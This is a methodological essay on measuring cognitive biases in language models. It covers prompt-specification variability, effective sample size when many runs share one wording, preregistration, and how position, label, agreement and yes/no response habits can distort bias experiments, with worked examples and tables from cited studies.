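Instructions that sound neutral can affect the score too. *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper from January 2026, reports that prompting models to decide rationally reduces their biases. But in *CogBias* (2026), a benchmark that sorts biases into four families, instructions meant to remove bias made models much less sensitive to the position of an answer but lowered their accuracy on judgment biases such as anchoring by 4.4%. A researcher who adds a line like "think carefully and avoid bias" only to tidy up the answers may therefore change the result.

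Asking a model for reasoning can change which effect appears, as it did for GPT-4o in Jiang and colleagues' test with the Linda and Bob examples. The rule for extracting a choice from the model's answer can also change the score, even if the text stays the same. For example, if a model writes "The sure option is tempting, but I would gamble", a script that records the first option named will record the wrong choice.

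### One anchoring experiment in 2,430 versions

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran one anchoring experiment in every combination of the following choices.

| Choice | Alternatives | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families | 9 |
| System prompt | A human-like persona, an incentive, or none | 3 |
| Anchor distance | High, medium or low | 3 |
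| Delivery of the anchor | Comparative, embedded or incidental | 3 |
| Content | Different estimation questions | 5 |
| Outliers | Included or excluded | 2 |

This gives 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications. Vaccaro computed an anchoring index for each one and plotted them as a specification curve, which shows every result side by side. Some indices were below zero, which means the estimates moved away from the anchor. Others were near zero, and some exceeded 1.0, which means the estimates moved further than the anchors did. The typical human range is 0.3 to 0.6. Depending on the specification, a researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring, and defended the design in each case.

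Testing several models does not solve the problem if the researcher can choose which ones to report. There are 84 ways to pick three of the nine models and 270 combinations of the other choices, so the same data could produce 22,680 reports on three models. Some will show three indices in the human range. Vaccaro imagines a paper that presents such a result as consistent evidence across model families, and calls this an "illusion of robustness".

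This can happen even to an honest researcher. Suppose a model has no anchoring bias, and each wording has a 5% chance of producing a significant result by luck. If the results are independent, a researcher who tries fifteen wordings has about a 54% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54). The researcher may then believe the wording that "worked" was simply the clearest.

Vaccaro offers the demonstration as an illustration and makes no claim about whether anchoring in language models is real. The spread is also a poor measure of how much trivial changes matter, because some of her choices aren't trivial. People may know the answer to one estimation question but not another, and Bose's results for known facts and invented quantities suggest that this difference alone can move a model's index from 0 to about 1. The distance between the anchors also matters arithmetically, because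 it is the divisor in the index. A random shift of 5 units adds 0.5 to the index when the anchors are 10 units apart, but only 0.05 when they are 100 apart.

The number of specifications also overstates the amount of data, since including and excluding outliers are two analyses of the same answers. However, Vaccaro did not vary temperature, and doing so could have widened the spread further. The demonstration supports the modest conclusion that one anchoring index from one specification provides very little information.

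### Eight biases in 45 models

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, varied the prompts on a much larger scale. They tested 45 models, from small ones such as Phi-3.5-mini to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7, on eight biases: anchoring, availability, confirmation, framing, interpretation, overattribution, prospect theory and representativeness. (Overattribution is the tendency to explain behaviour by character rather than circumstances.)

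In one study, researchers worked with psychologists to write 220 templates for decision scenarios, and a program filled each template in 25 ways, which made 5,500 scenarios. They wrote each scenario at five levels of detail, for a total of 27,500 prompts. They ran 20 models at several temperatures from 0.2 to 0.8 and the other models at a single temperature, and collected 2,887,500 responses.

The models gave answers consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. More detailed prompts reduced most of the biases, with availability bias falling the most, by 14.9%, but they increased overattribution by up to 8.8%.

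Models with more than 32 billion parameters tended to show less bias. The paper reports the size of this effect inconsistently. Its abstract says that larger size can reduce bias *in* 39.5% of cases, but its introduction says that it reduces bias *by up to* 39.5%. The benefit also seems to depend on the bias. On a scale where 1 means no biased answers, Phi-4 scored 0.82 for framing and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini scored 0.26, but both scored 0.99 for confirmation bias. These two models, like large and small models generally, differ in more than size, so size may not have caused the difference in framing.

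The levels of detail changed the content of the prompt as well as its style, because the highest level added true background information about the scenario. A person who had heard about a friend's frightening flight would also judge air travel differently after reading the accident statistics. An improvement at this level may therefore come from the model's use of relevant facts, so it doesn't establish that the model is sensitive to details a person would ignore.

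The scoring rules deserve as much attention as the prompts. Knipper and colleagues let the models answer freely, then used a program to find passages resembling each option and check whether the nearby words were positive or negative. The program could misread a reply that praises an option before rejecting it. They classed each answer as biased, unbiased or unrelated, and computed resistance to bias as one minus the biased share of all answers, including unrelated ones. A weak model can therefore seem resistant to bias because it often gives unrelated answers. For example, a model that gives 30 biased, 50 unbiased and 20 unrelated answers scores 0.70, but would score about 0.63 if the unrelated answers were excluded.

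### The same questions in three languages

Translating a reasoning problem should also leave it intact. In *Examining Cognitive Biases in ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 through Human Evaluation*, an early comparison across languages, Pantana, Castello and Torre (2024) found that ChatGPT 3.5's performance differed significantly between English, Spanish and Italian.

In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026) compared English, Hebrew and Russian. In August 2025 they ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on three questions at temperature 1, with 58 runs per question in English, 58 in Hebrew and 53 in Russian. They also collected answers from the same number of people in each language.

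One question asks whether "yes" or "no" is the more common word, or whether they are equally common. Another asks whether a word is more likely to have R as its first or third letter, which people tend to judge by how easily examples come to mind. The last is a version of Wason's card task in which an airline agent must decide which passengers to check against a rule about passports. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in English, Hebrew and Russian, in that order. These percentages are calculated from the paper's counts because some of its printed percentages don't match them.

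| Respondent | "Yes" or "no" | Position of R | Passport rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28, 67, 19 | 24, 24, 36 | 19, 29, 49 |
| GPT-4o | 3, 84, 92 | 59, 71, 94 | 84, 88, 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19, 100, 100 | 72, 72, 43 | 93, 95, 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34, 98, 30 | 95, 100, 70 | 100, 100, 100 |

The correct answer for "yes" and "no" changes with the language. In the text collections that Grander and colleagues consulted, "no" is more common in English and Hebrew, while "yes" is more common in Russian. A respondent who always chose "yes" would be wrong every time in English and right every time in Russian. GPT-4o did not always choose "yes", since it was usually right in Hebrew, but part of its jump from 3% in English to 92% in Russian could come from giving the same answer in both languages.

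The other two questions have the same correct answer in all three languages, so they are better evidence. On the question about the position of R, Gemini did best in English and GPT-4o in Russian, so the models' ranking depended on the language used. GPT-4o's accuracy on the passport rule fell from 84% in English to 45% in Russian, while the other two models scored above 90% in every language.

The cause of these differences is less clear. People's scores also changed with the language, and on the passport rule they did much better in Russian than in English. The Russian translation may have been easier for people and harder for GPT-4o, or the Russian-speaking participants, who were volunteers, may have been better at such problems. Grander and colleagues checked each translation by translating it back into English, but they used only one wording of each question per language, so they can't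 separate the effect of Russian from the effect of that particular text.

The models, but not the people, were also told not to use any knowledge of well-known puzzles or psychological instruments and to treat the item as new. Grander and colleagues argue that the differences should therefore not simply be attributed to the training data. But an instruction can't remove what a model has learned, and this one may have suggested that the question came from a well-known test.

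### Why a thousand runs are not a thousand participants

In all 58 English runs of the passport question, the same model answered the same prompt. The runs are good evidence of how that model answers that prompt. More runs would make the estimate more precise, but would not show how the model answers other prompts about the same rule.

Suppose a researcher writes *k* wordings of a test and runs each one *m* times, for a total of *n* = *km* runs. The variation in the answers has two parts: some wordings tend to produce the error more often than others, and the answers to a single wording vary between runs. Let σ² be the total variance and ρ the share of it that comes from differences between wordings. The variance of the overall average is then

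$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\rho\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{n} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr)$$

With *n* independent observations it would be σ²/*n*. The bracket shows how many times larger the variance has become, and dividing *n* by it gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

For ten wordings with 100 runs each and ρ = 0.5, this is

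$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1000}{1 + 99 \times 0.5} = \frac{1000}{50.5} \approx 20$$

The thousand runs therefore carry about as much information about the model's average over possible wordings as 20 independent observations. If 60% of the runs contain an error, the usual calculation for a thousand observations gives a margin of error of about 3 points. With 20 observations, the margin is about 22 points.

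A ρ of 0.5 is large but possible. It would arise if half of the wordings produced the error in about 85% of runs and the other half in about 15%. Researchers can estimate ρ from their own data only if they used several wordings. At temperature 0, repeated answers to a wording are almost always the same, so ρ is close to 1 and the effective sample size is close to the number of wordings.

The next table shows how to spend a thousand runs.

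| Design | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.5 | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1,000 runs | 2 | 10 |
| 10 wordings, 100 runs each | 20 | 92 |
| 100 wordings, 10 runs each | 182 | 526 |
| 1,000 wordings, 1 run each | 1,000 | 1,000 |

All four designs cost about the same to run. Adding runs to the ten wordings would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed *k*/ρ, which is 20 here. Even the figure of 2 for a single wording is optimistic, because a researcher cannot estimate ρ from one wording.

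The same reasoning applies to very large studies. Knipper and colleagues tested confirmation bias with 20 templates, each of which produced 125 prompts. If half of the variation in a model's answers came from differences between templates, the 2,500 answers at one temperature would carry about as much information as 40 independent ones. That is still far more than a single famous vignette provides, but the total of 2.8 million responses makes the results look more precise than they are.

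Every run uses the same trained model, which is why Bose found that repeated runs could not stand in for a population. Changing the prompt wording between runs does not make them equivalent to separate participants. Each student who answered the Linda problem brought a separate history to it, so the students' error rate is some evidence about students in general, while a thousand runs of GPT-4o are evidence about that one model. For a claim about language models in general, the sample size is closer to the number of models tested, and many of those share training data or design.

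### Run-to-run and wording-to-wording uncertainty

In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (*Electronics*, 2026), Pagliaro applied this distinction to eleven biases in eight models. He compared control and treatment prompts, and divided the uncertainty of each result into a statistical part, from the limited number of runs, and a systematic part, from the wording of the prompt. According to Bose's summary, the systematic part was larger for most of the biases. Many noticeable effects were significant when individual runs were analyzed, but failed a cautious test that counted wordings instead of runs.

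In an invented example, a researcher tests two biases with five wordings each and runs the control and treatment versions of each wording 100 times. The table gives the difference in error rate between the two versions, in percentage points.

| Bias | Effect for each of the five wordings | Average | Test statistic, counting runs | Test statistic, counting wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 19, 4, 12, 15, 5 | 11 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
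| Y | 32, 24, 8, −3, −6 | 11 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

If about half of the answers are errors, the average effect for each bias has a standard error of about 3.2 points when the researcher counts all 500 runs in each condition. Both averages are then 3.5 standard errors above zero, so both look firmly established.

The researcher counts wordings instead by treating the five effects as five observations. For bias Y, their standard deviation is 16.6, so the standard error of their average is 16.6/√5 ≈ 7.4, and the average is 1.5 standard errors above zero. With five observations, it would have to be about 2.8 standard errors above zero to be significant at the 5% level. Bias X passes this test because its effects differ by no more than chance variation between runs would produce.

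Both tests are correct, but they test different claims. The runs show that these five wordings of Y, taken together, change the model's answers, but not that another five would. "The model has bias Y" is a claim about wordings in general, so the second test is the relevant one. Pagliaro's stricter test therefore establishes fewer biases, even though the average effects are the same in both analyses.

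Failing the test is not evidence that a bias is absent, because with five wordings even a fairly large effect can fail. The two strongest wordings of Y may also have something in common that deserves a follow-up. In Pagliaro's results, the sunk-cost effect and anchoring on factual quantities were weak or negligible in all eight models, even before any such test.

### Sampling many wordings and analysing them together

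Using more wordings is an obvious and easy remedy, but it only works if they are a fair sample of the wordings the claim covers. Twenty paraphrases by one researcher, or by one model, may share the same habits of phrasing, so it is better to have several people write them without seeing any results. Researchers should also check that other people consider the wordings equivalent, rather than assume that a person would ignore the differences.

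Once there are several wordings, a mixed-effects model can estimate the average effect and its variation at the same time. In its simplest form,

$$y_{ij} = \alpha + u_i + (\beta + v_i)\,x_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *y*ᵢⱼ is the answer in run *j* of wording *i*, and *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 in the treatment condition and 0 in the control. The average effect is β. The term *u*ᵢ allows for wordings that produce higher answers in both conditions, and *v*ᵢ allows the effect to differ between wordings. The last term is the variation between runs.

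Since at least 2023, researchers have analysed language-model output with statistical models that account for dependence between texts. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, had ChatGPT repeatedly process its own previous output and measured which information survived. Because each text depended on the one before, they used a statistical model that allowed for differences between steps in the chain and between repetitions of the whole chain.

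If a researcher leaves *v*ᵢ out of the statistical model, the analysis assumes that the effect is the same for every wording, and Y may come out significant for the same reason as in the test that counts runs. Including *v*ᵢ also lets the researcher estimate how general the effect is. Subtracting the chance variation between runs from the spread of Y's effects leaves a standard deviation of about 15 points between wordings. If the effects follow a bell curve, about 77% of wordings would produce an effect in the expected direction and the rest in the opposite direction. Five wordings give only a rough estimate, but it is more useful than a verdict that the language model does or does not have the bias.

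A specification curve makes fewer assumptions, and can include choices such as outlier rules that don't fit easily into the equation. The percentage of specifications that show anchoring depends on which ones the researcher included, so a figure of 70% doesn't mean that anchoring is 70% likely to be real. Adding three more questions that the model can answer from memory would lower the percentage. To judge how many positive results would occur by chance, researchers can randomly reassign the labels "high anchor" and "low anchor" to the answers many times, and recompute the whole curve each time. They should also show which choices account for the spread in results, because anchoring that disappears only when the model knows the answer is a much more orderly result than anchoring that appears or disappears depending on the system prompt.

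*CogBias* describes its results as robust to changes in prompts and decoding. In all three of its models, response biases were the strongest, followed by information-processing, judgment and social biases. The paper suggests that this order reflects the models' architecture, but it measures the bias families in different ways. It reports response biases as the share of first-option choices (77% to 79%) and judgment biases as shifts of 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points. The shared order could come partly from these different measures and partly from similar training data.

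### Fixed model versions and preregistration

A report of bias applies to the model version tested. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) mentions a replication of classic cognitive tests on the latest commercial models, which no longer made the errors that earlier studies had reported. The direction of change can depend on the task. *Behavioral Economics of AI* found that more advanced or larger models gave more human-like responses in preference tasks, but often gave rational ones in belief tasks. Two studies of "GPT" or "Claude" can therefore disagree simply because they tested different versions.

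Naming the exact version helps, but may not be enough for a commercial model, because providers can change its behaviour without changing its name. Vaccaro advises researchers to record the date and the version of the provider's interface, and to keep the complete prompts and outputs. If a model's weights are public, researchers can identify the exact file. Her own paper, however, identifies the nine models only by family.

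Even when the model version is fixed, researchers can try many specifications and report only the best one. Preregistration addresses this problem by having researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analyses before they collect data. In Vaccaro's template for experiments on models, researchers state the model version, all settings, the full text of every prompt, the main outcome, the statistical test, and how they will treat refusals and unreadable answers. Researchers who plan to compare several wordings or models must list them all in advance and report every result.

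Psychology offers some evidence that such rules are useful. In a large replication project published in 2015, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. Vaccaro also cites research in which preregistered studies tended to find smaller effects and more null results than other studies. We would expect this if preregistration limited selective reporting, although researchers who preregister may also be more careful in other ways.

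Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because anyone who doubts the result can run it again. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it easy to search for a favourable specification. Her reply is convincing about the original study, since rerunning published code reproduces the chosen specification and doesn't reveal the ones the researcher abandoned. But low cost also makes it easy for someone else to try new wordings, which would be a stronger test than repeating the old ones.

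A more serious problem is that a researcher can run the whole experiment in an afternoon and then preregister the version that worked. This is much harder with human participants. Researchers who use Vaccaro's template must state how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and confirm that they have not yet collected the data for the main study. She admits that researchers can lie. They could reduce the need to trust their word by preregistering the design and the rules for writing items, then having someone outside the team write the wordings.

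Any single preregistered specification is still arbitrary. If a researcher registers one prompt and finds an anchoring index of 0.45, we can be more confident that the result was not selected, but we know no more about other prompts. Vaccaro proposes preregistering a set of specifications and a rule for combining them. Researchers can still explore, as long as they label the exploration and retest any surprising result on new data.

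### The reply that people are sensitive to wording too

Human results also depend on wording, as defenders of bias experiments on models may point out. The round prices in the bat-and-ball problem are one example. People also do much better on Wason's card task when the rule is about travelling to Manchester by car than when it is about letters and numbers. Schedl, Hertwig and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Effects and Biases in Large Language Models*, add that studies of models often borrow a particular kind of experimental set-up from psychology, and that this set-up itself affects how people perform.

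Sensitivity to wording does not by itself disqualify a result. If we rejected every effect that changed with a problem's content, we would have to reject most human effects too. Human studies that use a single vignette also have the same statistical weakness. The 85% error rate on the Linda problem measures how students responded to Linda, and testing a thousand more students would not show how they would respond to a different character. Psychologists needed other items to show that the conjunction fallacy was general.

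But the objection doesn't justify treating runs as participants, because the human studies at least sample many people. It also doesn't show that models and people are sensitive to the same things. Changing abstract cards to trips to Manchester gives people something familiar to reason about, which an extra line break doesn't. To find out whether a model is unusually sensitive, researchers need to give people and the model the same set of wordings and compare the spread of their results.

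Vaccaro's graph can't settle this, although it includes a band from 0.3 to 0.6 for the typical range in the literature on people. Each point for a model is the result from a single specification, and the specifications differ in features such as the question and the anchor distance. Results from single questions generally vary more than typical values, for people as well as models. If researchers gave people the same five questions with the same anchors and delivery methods, some of the human results would probably fall outside the band too. The comparison would show how much of the models' spread comes from the questions and how much from choices that make no difference to people.

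## The order and labels of the answers

A vignette that ends in a choice has to list the options in some order, usually with labels such as A and B. If a model tends to choose the first option, the order alone can produce what looks like the cognitive bias that the researcher is testing for, whereas many other prompt details only make a score less certain.

### Four response habits

Four biases can affect a model's answer regardless of the options' content. A model may favour a position, such as first place in the list, or a label, such as "A" rather than "B". It may also agree with any statement it is given, or favour the word "yes" or "no".

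Agreeing and saying "yes" are easy to confuse. The table shows how four respondents would answer three questions about a contract clause.

| Question | Thinks the clause is valid | Agrees with any statement | Always says "yes" | Always says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you agree that this clause is valid? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Do you agree that this clause is void? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
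| Do you disagree that this clause is valid? | No | No | Yes | No |

The second question reverses the statement, which exposes both the agreeable respondent and the one who always says "yes". Only the third question distinguishes between them, because a respondent has to answer it with "no" to agree that the clause is valid.

If A always comes first, swapping the contents of A and B changes both the position and the label of each answer, so the swap can't separate the effects of position and label. To separate them, an experimenter has to print B above A in some of the prompts or remove the labels.

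A label preference can arise directly from token probabilities. When a model answers with a single letter, the letter's probability depends partly on the option behind it and partly on how likely that letter is at this point in any text. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, treat the observed probability as a product of the two parts:

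$$P_{\text{observed}}(\text{label}) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(\text{label}) \times P_{\text{content}}(\text{option})$$

Suppose a model's prior is 0.7 for the label A and 0.3 for B. If it has no preference between the options, it chooses A 70% of the time. If its preference for one option is 0.9, it chooses that option 95% of the time when it is labelled A (0.63 against 0.03) and 79% of the time when it is labelled B (0.27 against 0.07). Moving the option changes the result by 40 points when the model is undecided, but by only 16 when it is fairly sure. The prior can therefore affect answers to a bias experiment such as the disease-framing problem more than answers to an easy exam question, because the framing problem has no right answer for the model to prefer.

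Models may prefer one position in a list because the right answer appears there more often in the training text. The text may not be the only cause, since Zheng and colleagues found no consistent preference among models of different sizes trained on the same data. They suspect a complicated interaction between the data, the size of the model and the training settings. Post-training is an obvious possible cause of the tendencies to agree and to answer "no", because human raters may reward agreeable answers to some questions and cautious ones to others.

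### How a habit becomes a framing effect

Suppose a model has no framing effect but picks the first option 70% of the time. A researcher lists the sure option first in the gains version of the disease problem and second in the losses version. The model chooses the sure option in 70% of runs on the gains version and 30% on the losses version, so the researcher finds a framing effect of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. This is close to the human effect of 0.5, and the researcher could not detect the mistake from the answers alone.

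Counterbalancing means presenting the options in every order equally often. The sure option then comes first in half the runs of each version, so its share of the choices is (0.7 + 0.3)/2 = 0.5 in both, and the false effect disappears.

The average, however, does not show how much the order affects a model's choices. The next table gives the share of sure choices for three invented models, and the pull of first place, which is the difference in that share between the two orders.

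| Invented model | Sure option first | Sure option second | Average | Pull of first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, undecided and without an order habit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| G, picks the first option 70% of the time | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| H, always picks the first option | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Model H has not answered the question, but its average matches that of a model that rates the options equally. A paper that reports only the counterbalanced averages would describe all three models as unaffected by framing.

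A strong habit can also hide a real framing effect. Suppose a model would choose the sure option 72% of the time on gains and 22% on losses, as people do, but its prior for the first option is 0.95. By the product formula, it would choose the sure option in 98% and 84% of runs when that option comes first, and in 12% and 1% when it comes second. The averages are 55% and 43%, so the counterbalanced effect is 12 points instead of 50. Counterbalancing removes the false effect of order, but it can't restore an effect that the habit has hidden. Researchers should therefore report the results for each order as well as the average.

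### Positions and labels in multiple-choice tests

The best-known measurements come from Zheng and colleagues, who tested 20 models from 2023 and earlier on exam and common-sense questions. On MMLU, a large set of academic questions, Llama 30B scored 53.1% with the answers in their original order, 68.2% when every right answer was moved to A, and 41.2% when every right answer was moved to D. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score ranged from 60.9% with the right answers at D to 74.2% with them at C.

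To find out whether labels or positions were responsible, they compared how often a model chose the right answer when it appeared under each letter. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation of these rates was 5.5 points. It barely changed when they shuffled the letters so that B could come first (5.1), but fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters, so this model's bias came mostly from the labels. In Llama 30B and some other models, much of the variation remained without letters, and in two Llama 2 models it grew slightly on two of the three tests. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order and that it should be unbiased did not reduce the standard deviation (6.1).

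In *Cognitive Biases, Task Complexity, and Result Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Mina, Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues (2025) concluded that some effects previously attributed to a preference for common tokens were due to primacy and recency, which are preferences for the first and last options. They also found that the complexity of the task affected the strength of some biases. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a model's label preference on one test applies to another.

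Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. Every model chose "A" substantially more or less often than chance, and small models often chose it almost every time. Post-training did little to change the strength of this bias.

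When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged each model's answers over the possible orders, the base models' answers were close to an even split on almost every question. Americans' answers vary more from question to question. They divide about evenly between male and female, but most answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. On average, the models' adjusted answers were no closer to the census than to an even split. A model that splits its answers evenly will seem to resemble whichever group has the most evenly divided opinions, even though, like Model H, it may have expressed no opinion at all.

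Models' answers to moral vignettes also depend on how the options are presented. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined earlier work and found that this had confounded its results. Even changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected the answers. They concluded that the earlier claims about models' moral judgments were untenable.

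### Agreement with opposite statements

Personality questionnaires contain a ready-made test for agreement, because many include both a statement and its opposite. A respondent who agrees that they are extraverted should disagree that they are introverted. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, used this in a 50-item test with answers from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). They reversed the scores on the opposite statements by subtracting them from 6, then took the difference between the two averages:

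$$\text{agree bias} = \text{average on statements} - \text{average on opposites, after reversal}$$

Someone who answers 4 out of 5 to both "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted" scores 4 on the first and, because the second is reverse-scored, 6 − 4 = 2 on the second. The difference between the two scores is the agree bias, which is 2 here and can be at most 4. The average was close to zero among about a million people who had taken the test online. GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each scored 1.5. GPT-4's score was higher than 89% of people's, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

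*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) reports a much larger test, in which 56 models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok, were given a 300-item personality questionnaire. Some models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, while others tended to disagree with both. Five small or medium-sized open models gave the same number in answer to every item.

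Meyer and colleagues estimate that response habits account for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, depending on the trait, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. They base this on the correlation ρ between average agreement with statements of a trait and average agreement with statements of its opposite. People who agree more with one set agree less with the other, so ρ was between −0.69 and −0.82 in the human sample. In the models it was between +0.61 and +0.81. Under their assumptions, the share of variance due to response habits is (1 + ρ)/2.

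These percentages describe differences between models, so they can be high either because the response habits are strong or because the models hardly differ in anything else. If all 56 models had been trained to be the same pleasant assistant, even a tiny response habit would account for nearly all of the remaining variation. The size of the habit in each model is more informative. Averaged over personality and risk tests on a common scale, it was 0.48 for open models, 0.23 for commercial ones and 0.09 for the average person.

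The risk tests included choices between lotteries, which resemble bias experiments more than a questionnaire does. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that tends to choose B will appear consistently risk-seeking. The remedy, as with statements, is to put the risky lottery under A in half of the problems.

### "Yes" and "no" in moral dilemmas

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 Instruct on moral dilemmas whose questions could be reversed. In one everyday example, your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. One version asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on it. A respondent who prefers to do nothing will answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the second, while one who favours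 the word "no" will contradict itself by answering "no" to both.

Most of the models preferred inaction and also leaned towards "no". 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, in dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between the two forms of the question, and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

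In the last experiment, which Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, the chat version of Llama 3.1 had a strong yes–no bias, but the base version did not, and neither did Centaur, the version trained on data from psychology experiments. This is good evidence that post-training for chat introduced the bias in Llama 3.1. Meyer and colleagues doubt that post-training explains response habits in general, because a reward for agreement should push every model the same way. But they tested no base models, and different companies' post-training may push models in different directions.

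Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, also concludes that in English models favour "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement, but his counts don't support this. He asked five models questions about legal texts in several forms, including "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" A consistent respondent says "no" to exactly one of these two questions, so "no" should make up half of the pooled answers. The table gives the counts for the 3,394 English items.

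| Model | "No" to "Do you agree?" | "No" to "Do you disagree?" | Share of "no" in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,115 | 1,390 | 37% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,978 | 734 | 40% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 837 | 1,605 | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2,105 | 269 | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 1,977 | 1,476 | 51% |

Four of the five models said "yes" more often than "no", and GPT-4o was almost balanced. Braun reached a different conclusion because the baseline for every count of "no" was the number of times the model chose the second option in a neutral question ("valid" or "void"). For the "disagree" question, however, "no" corresponds to the first option.

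The counts show a shift towards disagreement. GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times in the neutral form, but accepted the same answer only 1,417 times when asked whether it agreed and 1,476 times when asked whether it disagreed. The other four models shifted in the same direction. Order may explain part of this shift, because the neutral question always listed the same option first, and a preference for the first option would have inflated the neutral count.

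### Reasoning models in 2026

The most thorough attempt to separate the habits in current models is Huang's *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026). It covers about 1.35 million answers to 20 moral dilemmas from ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, tested in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning. Huang asked the models either whether they approved of an action or whether they opposed it. He paired each wording with both orders of "yes" and "no", then repeated the test with neutral labels such as A and B to see whether a model preferred the affirmative answer even without the word "yes".

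All the measures run from −1 to 1. A model that always says "no" scores −1 on the simple comparison of the two questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91, of which −0.70 came from a tendency to choose the word "no" and −0.21 from a tendency to choose the option printed last. With neutral labels, it had almost no preference between affirmative and negative answers (0.04), so the score does not show a general tendency to reject things.

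GPT-5.6 Luna showed the opposite pattern. Without reasoning it scored only −0.08 on the simple comparison, so it would have passed an ordinary counterbalanced test. But with neutral labels its preference for the affirmative answer was 0.42, the largest of any configuration. It tended to say that it approved when asked whether it approved, and that it opposed when asked whether it opposed. The score on the simple comparison may have been small because, in the yes–no format, a bias against the word "yes" cancelled out this tendency. The result resembles agreement with whatever is stated, though the prompts expressed no opinion for the model to flatter.

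Reasoning helped, but unevenly. It moved Sonnet 4.5's score 0.70 closer to zero. As Luna's reasoning setting increased, its preference for the affirmative answer fell from 0.42 to 0.32 and then 0.22, while the simple comparison stayed between −0.07 and −0.09. A researcher using only that comparison would have missed both the preference and its decline. Asking a model to reason also does not guarantee that it will. At the low setting, Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning in 99.1% of calls.

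All 23 configurations had at least one measure that differed significantly from zero. However, each configuration had about a dozen measures and Huang did not correct for multiple tests, so chance alone would often produce one significant result. Effects of −0.70 and 0.42 are still far too large to be due to chance. Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning had small values throughout.

His results also confirm that the habits matter most when a model is close to undecided. He describes this with

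$$p_{\pm} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

where θ is the model's leaning on a dilemma, measured separately with rating scales, *m* is the push from the response format, and *s* is how gradually the answer changes as the leaning does. When θ is far from zero, the push makes almost no difference. A small average bias can therefore mean that the model resists the push or just that the dilemmas were easy for it. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas and still showed hardly any push. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small average, but it was close to undecided on only three.

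### Permutation, probability correction and free text

Permutation, or asking in every order and averaging the results, works on any model and needs only the answers. Two options require two prompts, but four require 24. Zheng and colleagues reduce the 24 to four by rotating the list so that each option appears once under each letter. This balances position and label together but doesn't show which one mattered. Agreement between both orders can also be a condition for a valid score, as it is in *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023), which reports that one of OPT-13B's trait scores fell from 3.55 to 2.38 when the options were reversed.

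Probability correction estimates the model's preference for each label and removes it from the answers. In PriDe, Zheng and colleagues' method, the researcher permutes the options on a small share of the items, perhaps 5%, to estimate the prior for each label, then divides that prior out of the answers to the remaining items. This can recover effects that plain averaging shrinks. In the invented example with a prior of 0.95, it restores the original 72% and 22%.

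But the method needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and it assumes that the prior doesn't depend on the order of the options. In a bias experiment, the prior must also be the same in both conditions or be estimated separately for each. Correction is also unsuited to a model that reasons first, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model writes the letter. Any habit will have affected the reasoning, so it can't be detected from the letter's probability.

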